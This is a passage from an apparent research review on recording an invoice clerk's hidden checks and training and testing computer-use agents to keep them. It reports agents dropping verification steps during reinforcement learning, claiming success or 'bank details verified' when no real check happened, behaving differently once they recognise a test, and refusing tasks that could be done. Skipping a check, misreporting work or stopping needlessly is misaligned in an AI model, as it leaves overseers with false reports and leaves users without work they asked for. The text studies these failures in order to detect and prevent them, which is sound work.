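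The simulated customers in these interviews had a list of the requirements, so the test measured whether the interviewer asked the right question. But the clerk may not know the answer even when asked the right question. In a small test, six students played customers and rated the interviewer's effectiveness at 5.87 out of 7, against 5.11 for the next best. They had read a description of their role beforehand, so they too had most of their answers ready.

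OntoAgent avoids tedious questions by dropping a topic once the customer says there is nothing more to add. This works for customers who know what they want, but it could do harm if someone used it to find hidden checks. A clerk who no longer notices her comparison might say there is nothing special about bank details, and OntoAgent would then drop the topic it should pursue. It would be safer to ask for a recent example first.

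*KUPAS MASTER* (2026) describes a commercial platform that turns interviews and work records into skills for agents. Shanghai Kupas Technology, which sells the platform, produced the report with Tongji University. Its format for recording a case has six parts: context, cues, judgement, action, boundaries and outcome. Action includes stopping conditions, and boundaries include the point at which the expert must refer a case to someone else. In one example, a mediator in workplace injury disputes may give advice but must send unresolved cases to arbitration or the courts.

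The format also keeps a practitioner's own account separate from explanations a model proposed, and marks missing reasons as missing. This would help reviewers catch checks that models can invent when they reconstruct someone's reasoning. A reviewer could see that the model had suggested "the account number matches" and ask the clerk whether they had checked it.

For the evaluation, the company took material from 20 of the platform's users and had three systems answer 177 professional questions. The base model scored 70.63 out of 100, the same model with a search tool for the raw material scored 79.75, and the full platform scored 89.58. On "boundaries and compliance", which covers limits on what the agent may do, they scored 74.52, 79.19 and 88.23, respectively.

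A language model gave all the scores, and the company was evaluating its own product. The last two systems both had access to the interviews, so comparing them can't show what the interviews contributed. The questions required written answers, and an agent that describes the right boundary may still cross it when making a payment. The evaluation didn't separately test whether an agent stops when it should.

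*BC Protocol* (2026) proposes a dialogue between two experts as a source of training data, and argues that language models need natural chains of reasoning instead of the if-then rules that engineers used to extract for expert systems. If-then rules are still useful for recording when to stop. The clerk can confirm or correct "If the account numbers differ, leave the invoice unpaid", whereas a page of natural reasoning could leave the exact condition vague.

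### Asking about altered invoices

A recording of a clerk processing a good invoice captures the details of a real case, but nothing in it makes her stop. An interviewer can ask when she would stop, but her answer relies on what she remembers or imagines. The interviewer can combine the two methods by altering a recorded case and asking the clerk what she would do. The last phase of the critical decision method already includes "what if" questions, but here the clerk sees the changed invoice on her screen instead of having to picture it.

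With the clerk, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Copy several recorded invoices, with their supplier files, into a test version of the accounting software that can't send money.
2. Change one thing in each copy, such as the account number, the amount, the date or the supplier's address. Leave some copies unaltered.
3. Mix the copies and let her process them as usual, without explaining anything.
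4. After each stop, ask what she noticed.
5. Make further copies with smaller or different changes, to find out where the rule begins and ends.

The interviewer doesn't have to know about the account check in advance. A program can change each field on the screen in turn, and the changes that make the expert stop will show which fields matter to her. This method also relies less on her explanations, because she decides whether to stop before she explains why. DAgger also asks an expert what to do in new situations, but those situations depend on the learner's actions, whereas here the interviewer chooses them.

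Altered cases can also separate explanations that a recording can't distinguish. Suppose the only recorded stop was on an invoice that had the wrong account number and was also the month's largest. To find out why the expert stopped, the interviewer can ask about versions of the invoice with both features, each one alone, and neither.

| | 400 euros | 9,500 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Account numbers match | Pays | Pays |
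| Account numbers differ | Stops | Stops |

If the clerk responds as in the table, the size of the invoice doesn't affect whether she stops. If she had stopped only in the bottom-right cell, her rule would need both conditions. With six fields, changing one at a time takes seven versions, including the unaltered one, while testing every combination takes 64 ($2^6$). A practical compromise is to start with single changes and then combine the ones she mentions in the interview.

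A few cases can reveal a rule, but they can't show that the clerk applies it reliably. Someone who catches only 55% of mismatches would still stop at five out of five about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). The clerk will probably also be more careful than usual because she knows that someone is watching. That matters less if the aim is to learn what she thinks a careful clerk should do, and ordinary records can show how often she does it.

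The closest published work to this design is St-Martin's, which showed experts the same recorded cases but did not alter them. It is reasonable to expect the design to help recover hidden checks from office recordings, but this still has to be tested. An experiment would need clerks whose checks the researchers already knew, and would compare how many of those checks the clerks mentioned in a plain interview, an interview using the recording, and an interview using altered copies.

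Changing the fields on the screen won't reveal every check that relies on something else, such as a phone call or a printed list, so the interviewer should also ask the clerk about any stop on an unaltered copy. It may be a false stop, or the clerk may have remembered that the supplier wrote last week to say it was closing its old account.

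## Putting checks into training data and keeping them there

Once the interviewer has the clerk's rule in her own words, someone still has to give that rule to an agent, and later training can gradually erase it.

### Four forms of one check

A developer can use any of these forms, or several together.

| Form | The clerk's check in that form |
|---|---|
| Written condition in a skill | "Before paying, open the supplier file and compare the account numbers. If they differ, leave the invoice unpaid and tell the accounts manager." |
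| Completion test for a subtask | Subtask: verify the bank details. Complete when both account numbers have been on the screen and every digit agrees. |
| Stop action | A "hold invoice" command next to "pay", which requires a reason |
| Training cases | Pairs of invoices that differ only in the account number, where the right response is to pay one and hold the other |

A written condition is easy to add, but it should name exactly what has to differ. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tested a vaguer instruction, which reminded image-editing models that they may refuse a request that can't be completed. Three of the models then refused between 40.4% and 57.5% of the impossible requests, but the four whose refusals rose most also refused 17.6% to 35.6% of the possible ones. An office agent told only to "stop if something looks wrong" might also stop when it should continue.

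A stop action gives the agent something to do when the check fails. *RationalVLA* (2025) describes a robot model with a special output that rejects a faulty instruction and ends the current task, so the robot can go on to the next one. The clerk works the same way. But an agent that has a stop action must still learn when to use it. *VLN-NF* (2026) studies agents searching for objects that may not exist, and found that adding a "not found" action could make an agent give up too early.

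When the agent stops, the reason it gives helps whoever handles the invoice next. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small language model to refuse an unanswerable question, then ask for or identify the missing information. The agent's hold message could follow the same pattern: "The account number on the invoice ends in 4471, but the one in the supplier file ends in 4417. Has this supplier changed banks?"

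Training cases take the most work, but the altered invoices from the interview can serve as these cases because the clerk has already decided which ones to pay.

### Completion tests in UI-Mate

Tencent's *UI-Mate*, from August 2026, turns a recorded demonstration into a list of subtasks. Each has a goal, a completion test and a description of the recorded actions. The agent gets a checklist of all the goals but details of only the current subtask. When the live screen satisfies the test, the agent reports the subtask complete. With $n_t$ for the current subtask at step $t$, and $N$ subtasks in all,

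$$n_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\min(n_t+1,\,N) & \text{if the agent reports completion}\\ n_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

On a mismatched invoice, the test "every digit agrees" never passes, so the agent should never reach the payment. But the formula has no branch for a failed test. An agent that keeps trying to make the test pass could overwrite the number in the supplier file, so the test needs a stop action for when it fails. The agent also judges for itself whether the test has passed, and it may be wrong.

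The Tencent team was concerned that a model might copy the next step of the demonstration without looking at the screen, so the training data include three situations. In most examples, the demonstration fits the screen and the model should follow it. In others, it fits only partly and the model has to correct the steps that don't fit. In the rest, it is irrelevant and the model should ignore it. During training, the team also left small steps such as scrolling and closing pop-ups out of the demonstration, but kept them among the actions the model had to learn. This is much safer for checks than deleting the steps from both.

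The team tested a 27-billion-parameter model with and without a demonstration:

| Tasks | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 from OSWorld | Average score | 40.27% | 65.75% |
| 33 office tasks | Average progress | 67.85% | 81.14% |
| 33 office tasks | Fully completed | 17.17% | 35.35% |
| 10 long tasks, mostly building games | Average score | 76.76% | 81.15% |

The OSWorld tasks were ones the model had failed without demonstrations, which biases the comparison in their favour, but the score still fell on four of the 30. Each demonstration showed the same task the agent then had to do. These comparisons also remove the whole demonstration at once, so they can't show how much the completion tests or the mismatched training examples contributed.

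One case that does involve a check is a visa application, where the demonstration showed someone enlarging the documents and cross-checking the figures before submitting the form. An agent given this demonstration noticed that a certificate for $12,000 fell short of the required $18,000, found a second certificate for the full amount and scored 99.5%. Without the demonstration, the agent submitted the first certificate and scored 24.5%. The cross-check was visible in the recording, whereas the clerk's comparison often isn't.

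### Filtering for approval and for speed

Developers usually generate many more runs than they train on, and the filter determines which checks stay in the training data. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Microsoft models that operate a web browser. GPT-5.4 produced most of the training runs by attempting tasks, with another model playing the user. A run had to pass three filters, for correctness, efficiency and behaviour at critical points.

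A critical point is a step where the agent should pause and consult the user. A language model first classifies each task by whether the user has authorised any irreversible action, specified the task fully, and supplied the necessary personal information. These three conditions give eight types of task, each with its own expected behaviour. The filter rejects any run that passes a critical point without approval.

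This works well for stops where the agent lacks permission. An agent asked to book a flight, with no permission to buy, should fill in the form and then ask. But suppose the clerk's manager writes, "Pay this invoice from the attached details. You have my permission to submit it." All three answers are yes, so the agent is expected to complete the form and submit it without pausing. The account numbers could still differ, but the filter tests only whether the agent had permission, so it doesn't protect the clerk's check that the payment is right.

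The efficiency filter could remove her check altogether. A language model judge rates each run from 1 to 5, and only runs rated at least 4 go into the training data. Awadallah and colleagues list "repeated state-checks", redundant clicks and unnecessary navigation as common inefficiencies, and they want to avoid training a model that is correct but slow. The judge could easily count opening the supplier file as unnecessary.

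The correctness filter wouldn't compensate for this. On the team's sandboxed websites, it compares the database before and after any task that changes data. Reading an account number doesn't change the database, so the filter gives the same result whether or not the run checked the number.

Suppose half of the successful runs on good invoices include the comparison. If the efficiency filter rejects 40% of those, and 10% of the runs that go straight to payment, the share with the comparison falls to

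$$\frac{0.5\times 0.6}{0.5\times 0.6+0.5\times 0.9}=40\%$$

These rates are invented, and the loss of useful checks is inferred from how the filter works, not measured. A good judge might accept one comparison before a payment and object only to the third. A developer who has recovered the clerk's rule can reduce the risk by listing the comparison as a required step, so the judge doesn't count it as waste.

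Some correct stops are also lost on live websites, where a safeguard ends and discards any run in which the agent asks the simulated user about a real checkout, login or message. This protects other people's websites, but the agent may have been right to ask. Runs on the sandboxed sites can replace some of the discarded ones because a purchase there does no harm.

### Keeping refusals and missing confirmations

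In *JoyInside-VLM-Agent*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out rules under which stopping can count as success. Their model, from the Chinese retailer JD.com, controls robots and smart toys. They record why a run ended separately from whether it achieved the goal, so the training data can include appropriate refusals. Under this rule, a recording of the clerk leaving a bad invoice unpaid would stay in the data.

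Li and colleagues keep recoveries only if the environment caused the failure, for instance through a timeout, and the agent then kept to the rules. If the agent itself broke a rule, they exclude the run from supervised training, even if the agent later corrected itself. For example, they would exclude a run in which the agent released a payment before comparing the numbers. The drawback is that the model gets fewer examples of noticing its own mistakes. The OpenCUA researchers said they kept runs with mistakes to provide such examples.

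Runs that break a rule can still be used for training. Li and colleagues pair each one with an acceptable run of the same task from the same starting point, and train a reward model to prefer the acceptable run. A missing confirmation is one of the faults they use. In the clerk's case, both runs could pay the same valid invoice, but only one would compare the numbers first. The reward model would then learn to prefer the check even when it doesn't change the outcome, which is when an efficiency filter is most likely to treat it as waste. The published scores are for the complete system, so they don't measure how much these rules help.

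### How reinforcement learning can wear a check away

After learning from examples, many agents go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training makes actions that lead to high rewards more likely. Suppose the reward is 1 if the invoice ends up in the right state and 0 otherwise. Let $q$ be the share of training invoices with a wrong account number, and $c$ the chance that comparing account numbers spoils a run, perhaps because the agent runs out of steps. The average reward is $1-c$ for an agent that always compares the numbers and $1-q$ for one that never does, so the check increases the average reward only if $q>c$.

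With $q=2\%$ and $c=3\%$, the careful agent scores 0.97 and the careless one 0.98, so training favours dropping the check. If the developer plants faults in 20% of the invoices, the careless agent scores only 0.80. If every training invoice is good, any penalty for checking, however small, makes skipping the check score higher.

A check that has nearly disappeared is also hard to relearn. GRPO, a common training method, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards. If the agent now checks only 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts on a bad invoice includes the check is 7.7% ($1-0.99^8$). Otherwise, all eight attempts make the same wrong payment and earn the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from comparing them.

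In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) observed a similar decline in agents that repair software. Running a test is a visible check, so they could count how often the agents did it. They compared the first ten training updates of each epoch (one pass through the training tasks).

| Training set-up | Tests per run, first epoch | Tests per run, second epoch | Change | Success after training |
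|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 2.87 | 1.58 | −45% | 35.3% |
| With written repair advice | 3.16 | 1.78 | −44% | 38.3% |
| With advice, testing tools and reminders | 2.83 | 1.21 | −57% | 41.9% |

The success rates are averages over three sets of repair tasks. All three agents improved on the untrained model's 31.1%, so a developer who tracked only task success would have had no reason to look for a problem. The largest decline was in the agent that had a testing tool and reminders to use it.

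Tang and colleagues caution that these are descriptive figures from one training run per set-up and don't establish the cause. The agents may have become careless, or they may have stopped running uninformative tests. The second epoch also repeats the same 1,058 tasks, so familiarity might explain some of the decline.

A second model examined the runs and changed the tool that prepares the finished repair so that the tool runs the relevant tests automatically. Another addition reports any failure before the agent submits. With these and some other changes, average success reached 44.9%, compared with 41.9% for the agent that kept its earlier tools. Weighted by the number of tasks, the difference was 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.3).

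The clerk's firm could do the same by having the "pay" command compare the account numbers and refuse to pay if they differ. The agent then can't skip the comparison, however it was trained. This works only for checks that someone has already recovered and a program can carry out. The check also stays outside the model, so the agent must keep the tool. When Tang and colleagues took the final tools and reminders away from their best agent, its success fell by 4.7 to 7.7 points on the three sets of tasks.

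### Training on tasks that should end in a stop

The most direct way to make stopping worthwhile is to add impossible tasks to the training data. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which language models decline to answer by more than 80%. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable maths questions, the models largely regained the ability to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The benefit also carried over to factual questions.

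Agents that operate computers show a similar problem. In *ZeroGUI* (2025), reinforcement learning raised one model's success by 4.5 points on the possible tasks in OSWorld but by only 2.5 on the whole set. If about 8% of the tasks were impossible, as in the original benchmark, the score on those must have fallen by about 20 points. The researchers report that adding some generated impossible tasks to the training data greatly eased the problem.

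Many training pipelines can't easily produce such tasks. *UI-Mate* discards impossible tasks from the agent runs it collects. For reinforcement learning, it requires each task's automatic test to fail at the start and pass once someone has completed the task. A task with a bad invoice can't meet that requirement, because the invoice should be unpaid at both the start and the end. Requiring the agent to mark the invoice "on hold" would solve this, because stopping correctly would then change something that a program can test.

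*OS-Helix* (2026) acknowledges the same gap in its own training data, which its developers built around goals that an agent can reach. It also notes that a task that is impossible by clicking may be possible for an agent that can also write code. If the accounting software greys out the "pay" button on a disputed invoice, such an agent might release the payment another way. The training case therefore has to specify whether the obstacle is a technical one that the agent may work around or a reason to stop.

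One way to create impossible tasks in bulk is to modify possible ones. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removes a tool that the task depends on. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one that studied pauses in robot demonstrations) instead change a requirement or something in the environment, and keep the original task for comparison. This resembles altering one field on the clerk's invoice.

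Chen and colleagues used these pairs to improve an agent based on GPT-5.5 without retraining the model. An automatic search rewrote the agent's instructions and the software around it, keeping the version with the best score. One search counted only correct stops, and another counted correct stops and completed tasks equally. On 64 new customer-service tasks for a shop, half of them impossible, the results were:

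| Version of the agent | Correct stops | Possible tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 25.0% | 59.4% |
| Chosen for correct stops only | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| Chosen for both | 31.3% | 59.4% |

Rewarding only stops halved the useful work and did not increase correct stops on new tasks, although the score on the tasks used in the search had risen from 42.2% to 60.9%. The version chosen for both stops and useful work made no false stops on the 32 possible tasks, but it stopped correctly on only two more tasks than before. On 45 possible command-line tasks, it averaged 0.7% false stops, compared with 4.4% for the version chosen for stops alone. The two searches started separately and involved some chance, so the difference in scoring may not fully explain the difference in results.

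The agents did worst when the obstacle appeared only after they had started work. None of the three versions stopped correctly on any of the 11 new shop tasks of this kind. The clerk's mismatch is the same kind of obstacle, because a bad invoice looks payable until someone opens the supplier file. The invoices in her training cases should also look payable at first, with no "disputed" label for an agent to rely on instead of the numbers.

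## How to test whether an agent has learned a check

An agent trained on bad invoices may still not compare the account numbers. To find out whether it does, a tester needs invoices that fail the check, because an agent that skips the check would pay good invoices just as a careful one would.

### What success scores leave out

Benchmarks commonly score an agent by the state it leaves behind, which hides a skipped check whenever that check would have passed. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives an example from airline customer service. The researchers' tool had predicted that the agent would cancel a booking and then fetch the record again to confirm the change. The agent skipped the second step but received the full reward because the final database and its message to the customer were right. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success" when an agent reaches a correct end state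 by breaking a mandatory rule.

Some graders are designed to ignore skipped checks. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) instructs its judge not to penalise an agent for leaving out non-critical verification steps if the result is correct. That is reasonable for measuring whether agents can finish tasks, but the score can't be used to test whether an agent has learned those checks.

Outcome scores can also count a correct stop as a failure. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), the browser agent Fara found the right flat on a rental site and reached the "Confirm and pay" page. It stopped there because its developers had trained it to stop before entering personal and payment details. This counted as a failure under the usual scoring, so the researchers added a measure called Safe Pass, which credits an agent for correctly doing everything within its permitted scope.

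### One fault for each check

Suppose that the interviews recovered five checks. The tester plants a different fault for each.

| Check | Planted fault | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The account number matches the supplier file | A valid number, four digits different from the one on file | Hold |
| The firm hasn't already paid this invoice | A copy of a paid invoice with a new date | Hold |
| The total matches the purchase order | A total that is 90 euros too high | Hold |
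| Orders beginning with 7 need a warehouse signature | Such an order without a signature | Hold |
| The payment went through | The software reports "paid", but the bank has rejected the payment | Report the failure |

Each test invoice has only one fault. If an invoice had both a wrong total and a wrong account number, an agent that caught either would stop, and the tester couldn't tell which check it had learned.

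An agent that holds a mismatched invoice might be relying on general knowledge of invoice fraud instead of anything it learned from the clerk. The signature check is a better test because it is a house rule that no model could guess. If the agent holds unsigned orders beginning with 7 and pays other unsigned orders, it has almost certainly learned the rule from what the firm gave it.

An agent can also catch a fault for reasons that have nothing to do with the check. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, a benchmark for methods that audit agents, set five conditions for a valid planted fault:

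1. The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
2. A simple program that uses only traces of how the testers made the faults can't find it.
3. Faulty and clean runs are otherwise similar.
4. The label comes from where the testers planted the fault, not from the output of a detector.
5. People who review a sample agree that the faults are real, and the underlying record doesn't rely on inferred information.

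The faults they created didn't meet all five conditions. For one set, they took records of successful software repairs and redirected or removed a link between two steps. In the unedited records, every event involving a file links to the previous event involving the same file. A program that looked only for breaks in this pattern found all 188 faults and flagged none of the 188 originals. For another set, they changed values in customer-service records and rebuilt the links from the altered data. This avoided the broken links, but they still considered it undetermined whether these faults met the first three conditions, and nobody had yet reviewed a sample from either set. They therefore treat neither set as evidence of how well the auditing methods work.

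Invoices can have similar giveaways. If the editing program saves altered invoices in a different font, an agent could hold them all without reading an account number. An IBAN, the international format for account numbers, contains check digits, so a careless alteration usually produces an invalid number that the payment software rejects. The tester can train a simple classifier on everything about the invoices except the two account numbers. If it can identify the invoices with a wrong account number, they contain a giveaway other than the mismatch.

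The agent must also be able to catch the fault. For *SSCBench*, a test of customer-service agents, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) accepted a fault only if they could show that a sequence of ordinary steps would reveal it before the agent used the wrong information. The steps had to work in the faulty environment, with the agent's own permissions. In the invoice test, someone should log in as the agent and open the supplier file for each bad invoice. If the file won't open, a wrong payment doesn't show whether the agent learned the comparison.

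### A clean twin for every fault

Each faulty invoice needs a matching one that is identical except that it lacks the fault, so the agent should pay it. A pair counts as correct only if the agent pays the clean invoice and holds the faulty one. An agent gets no pairs right if it always pays, always holds, or decides only by whether the supplier is new. An agent that holds each invoice at random with probability $q$ gets $q(1-q)$ of the pairs right on average, which is at most 25%.

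The tester should edit both twins, so that signs of editing don't reveal the faulty one. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) takes this approach with records of agents' work. In one of its templates, both versions contain the same denial that the agent sent anything outside, but only the faulty one contains a message that contradicts it. For the account check, the tester can put a new number on both invoices and enter it in the supplier file only for the clean one. For the house rule, the clean twin is an unsigned order beginning with 6.

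The agent should handle the clean and faulty versions of an invoice in separate sessions, so that it can't compare them. It must also be able to pay the clean one, because an agent that can't operate the payment form will leave every bad invoice unpaid and seem very careful. For this reason, He and colleagues ran a faulty case only if the same agent had first solved the clean version. Testers who do this should report how many cases they excluded, since those may be the harder ones.

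### When the fault appears and how visible it is

A mismatch present from the start tests whether the agent checks before paying, and the false "paid" message in the table tests whether it checks afterwards. *BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) used faults like this to test language models that control robots. In its text simulation, some faults produce an error message, while others produce a false report of success, such as that the robot has arrived when it is at the wrong viewpoint. The tasks, completion requirements and agent settings are the same with and without the faults, so a change in success reflects how the agent handles them.

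A lost reply creates a different problem. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tests faults including one in which the server carries out an action but its reply never reaches the agent. If this happens with a payment, the agent sees only a time-out. Paying again could send the money twice, but doing nothing could leave the supplier unpaid if the first attempt failed. Wang points out that when two situations look identical to the agent but require different actions, better reasoning can't guarantee the right choice. The tester should therefore give the agent a way to look up the payment's status, and should record whether the agent uses it before trying again.

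The tester can also vary how hard the mismatch is to notice. The account numbers might differ in every digit or only in two, and the supplier file might be open already or several clicks away. A colleague might change the file after the agent has read it, to test whether the agent looks again before releasing the money. The tester should first ask the clerk whether she would look again herself. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) grades each type of fault by how difficult it should be to diagnose, and logs every activation in a separate record. With such a log, the tester can exclude runs where the fault never took effect.

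### Comparing what the agents received

To find out where an agent's ability came from, the tester gives the same cases to three versions of it. They receive the demonstration alone, the demonstration plus the recovered check, or neither. The model, software, permissions and step limit stay the same. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Share of faults caught | Neither | Demonstration alone | Demonstration plus check |
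|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong account number | 70% | 72% | 96% |
| House rule | 0% | 1% | 94% |

Here the model already compared account numbers most of the time, and the demonstration added almost nothing. Adding the recovered check made a large difference, especially for the house rule. Another version of the test could give the agent the demonstration and a reminder to "check carefully", to find out whether it needed the rule itself or only a general reminder.

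As another control, the tester could vary the house rule, telling half the agents that orders beginning with 7 need a signature and the other half that orders beginning with 4 do. If each group holds only the unsigned orders that its own rule covers, prior knowledge can't explain the difference between the groups.

Because all versions get the same cases, the tester can compare them fault by fault. Suppose two versions give different results on 10 independent faults, and the one with the recovered check is right on all 10. If the versions were equally good, the chance of a 10–0 split in either direction would be 0.2% ($2\times0.5^{10}$).

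### Judging the final state and the report

An agent may report that it held an invoice when the payment has already gone out. Wang's benchmark therefore bases its outcome labels on the stored data and a complete log, not on the agent's final message. The seven labels could apply to the invoices as follows.

| Wang's label | In the invoice test |
|---|---|
| Completed | The agent paid a good invoice once, to the right account |
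| Safely aborted | It started to pay a bad invoice, found the fault and cancelled |
| Safely refused | It left a bad invoice unpaid and gave the reason |
| Safely escalated | It sent a bad invoice to the accounts manager |
| Unsafely committed | It paid a bad invoice, or paid a good one twice |
| Unnecessarily failed | It left a good invoice unpaid |
| Unresolved | It ran out of steps without a clear result |

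Wang also records separately whether the agent reached the requested state and whether it acted correctly. An agent that is asked to pay a bad invoice and holds it instead has acted correctly without reaching the requested state. The tester should also compare the agent's message with the stored data, because a manager may act on a false report.

An unpaid invoice doesn't prove that the agent stopped correctly, since it may have crashed. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for structural-engineering agents. When an agent should not run an analysis, the benchmark gives credit only if the agent also asks for the missing information or gives the explanation that the scenario requires. The log must also show no analysis result and no attempt to run an analysis. In the invoice test, a correct stop would need a recorded hold, a reason that identifies the fault and no attempted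 payment.

If the agent pays a bad invoice, the tester needs to know why. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, labels why an agent ended its work. The agent may have finished after a successful check, finished without checking, dismissed a failed check, ignored one, or done no work. If it dismissed a failure as unrelated or already present, another label records whether it had tested that claim, left it unverified or contradicted the evidence. An invoice agent that finds a mismatch and pays because "the supplier has probably changed banks" has dismissed a failure without verifying its explanation. A confirmed change request would have supported the dismissal.

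Three language models assigned these labels independently, and the final label was decided by majority vote. The first author then labelled 180 stages of work without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the majority on why the agent ended its work in 165 of them (91.7%). *HINTBench* (2026) also makes a distinction that would be useful for payments. Booking a hotel without confirming the final price is a procedural error, whereas arranging shipment when the outcome of the payment is unknown is an error about the state of things.

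### Did it look before it acted?

The main measures are the miss rate on bad invoices and the false-stop rate on good ones. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* counts missing verdicts as errors in both groups. Counting unfinished runs the same way prevents an agent from improving its results by crashing.

Another measure is how often the agent looks before it acts. He and colleagues compare $T_E$, the step by which the agent has received enough evidence to contradict the fault, with $T_S$, the step at which it first uses the affected information. For a wrong account number, $T_E$ is when both numbers have appeared in the agent's inputs, and the use that matters most is releasing the payment:

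$$\text{before: }T_E<T_S\qquad \text{late: }T_S<T_E<\infty\qquad \text{never: }T_E=\infty$$

An agent that pays a bad invoice without ever opening the supplier file hasn't learned to look. If it had both numbers before it paid, it either misread them or has no working stop rule. Adding an instruction to open the file would help only the agent that never opened it. The tester has to establish for every run whether the agent opened the file before paying, because He and colleagues found that the order can vary even with the same agent and fault.

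Before using these measures on a real agent, the tester should try them on three simple scripts. With 59 pairs of invoices, a script that always pays should produce 59 missed faults and no false stops. One that always holds should produce no missed faults and 59 false stops, and one that compares the numbers should produce neither kind of error. Without this test, a count of zero could come from a detector that never works. Wang calibrated the benchmark's measures on known cases for the same reason.

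### How many faults are enough?

An agent that misses 5% of faults would catch 59 independent faults in a row only 4.8% of the time ($0.95^{59}$). Zero misses in 59 faults supports a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, while zero misses in 10 supports only a rate below 26%. If the agent misses one fault, the tester needs 93 faults in total to support the 5% limit, and should choose that number before seeing the results. Supporting a 1% limit requires 299 faults without a miss.

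These numbers apply to each check separately, so the five checks in the table would need 295 faults and as many twins. The faults also have to be independent. Suppose the tester makes 60 bad invoices from 12 suppliers, five from each, and the results for the same supplier have a correlation of 0.5. The 60 faults then carry about as much information as 20 independent ones:

$$\frac{60}{1+(5-1)\times0.5}=20$$

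If an agent misses none of 20 faults, the result supports only the claim that its miss rate is below about 14%. He et al. allowed for related cases by resampling whole groups of them, and they warn that the resulting interval describes only the groups in the test. Resampling doesn't help when there are no misses, because every new sample will also have none.

Running the same invoice 59 times would show whether the agent handles that invoice consistently, but not whether it can handle others. Some repetition is still useful. Qin and colleagues ran every scenario three times and called an agent's success stable only if it passed all three runs.

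### How many stops are justified?

Half of the test invoices are faulty, compared with 2% of the clerk's real ones, and this changes what a stop means. Suppose an agent catches 95% of faults and makes false stops on 5% of good invoices. In the test, 95% of its stops are justified. On 1,000 real invoices, it would correctly stop 19 of the 20 bad ones but also hold 49 good ones, so only about 28% of its stops would be justified:

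$$\frac{0.02\times0.95}{0.02\times0.95+0.98\times0.05}\approx28\%$$

A manager who finds nothing wrong with most of the held invoices may start approving them without looking. For 90% of the stops to be justified, the false-stop rate would have to fall to about 0.22%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the tester would need about 1,390 good invoices without a false stop, far more than the clean twins provide. The tester can add past payments that the firm knows to be correct.

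### Recognised tests and checks for show

An agent that recognises a test may be more careful than it would be at work. Supplier names such as "Test Company 4" or a batch in which every other invoice is bad could reveal the test. Mixing the faults into ordinary invoices at the real rate would help, but if that rate is 2%, testing 59 faults means processing 2,950 invoices. Running some of the same faults in two batches, one where faults are common and one where they are rare, would take fewer invoices. If the agent catches fewer faults in the second batch, the results from the first overstate how well it checks. If it catches the same number in both, it may still have recognised both as tests.

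Agents can also carry out a check without using the result. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that agents that work by typing commands almost always checked their work but missed many errors. The researchers separately measured how often agents checked, how many wrong solutions they detected and how often they raised a false alarm. To do this, they recreated the work as it stood when the agent first had a complete solution, and tested it independently.

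An invoice agent might similarly open the supplier file every time because its skill contains that step, write "bank details verified" and pay whether or not the account numbers match. It would have a perfect rate of looking but fail every pair for the account check. The tester can also remove the account number from the supplier file. An agent that still writes "verified" has made a false report, since it had nothing to compare.

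The test cases should also be separate from the altered invoices that the developer used for training. Otherwise the agent may pass only because it has memorised particular suppliers or learned how the editing program changes a number. Testing with kinds of alteration that were left out of training would show whether the agent can apply the rule to an unfamiliar mismatch.

Planted faults test only the checks that somebody has listed. Real invoices that the clerk refused can help find unlisted checks, if the firm kept them. The tester restores each invoice to its state before she refused it and gives it to the agent. If the agent pays it and none of the five checks explains why she didn't, the interviewer should ask her about that invoice.

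## What tests of agents have found

Researchers have mostly tested agents on either following a procedure taken from a recording or checking their own work, but an agent that takes over from the clerk needs to do both.

### Instructions written from a recording

*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 28 tasks in Windows programs, from saving a text file to adding a patient to a dental practice's records. Several of the programs were old business software that an agent can operate only through the screen. Each agent did every task twice, once with step-by-step instructions from experts and once with instructions that a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote from a single golden-path recording of an expert doing the task.

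After each run, a program checked the files, database records or windows for the intended change and for any unintended ones. Combining the program's result with the agent's own report gives four outcomes.

| Outcome | What the agent reports | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Valid success | The task is complete | The right result and no unwanted changes |
| Invalid success | The task is complete | A wrong result or unwanted changes |
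| Valid failure | It stopped, failed or ran out of time | No unwanted changes |
| Invalid failure | It stopped, failed or ran out of time | Unwanted changes |

Invalid successes are easy to overlook because the agent reports no problem. In one run, an agent added a new patient and reported success, but it had saved the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890.

The next table counts both invalid outcomes as unsafe side effects.

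| Agent | Valid success, expert's instructions | Valid success, from recording | Unsafe side effects, expert's instructions | Unsafe side effects, from recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 50.0% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 53.6% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% | 46.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 25.0% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1% | 10.7% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
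| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

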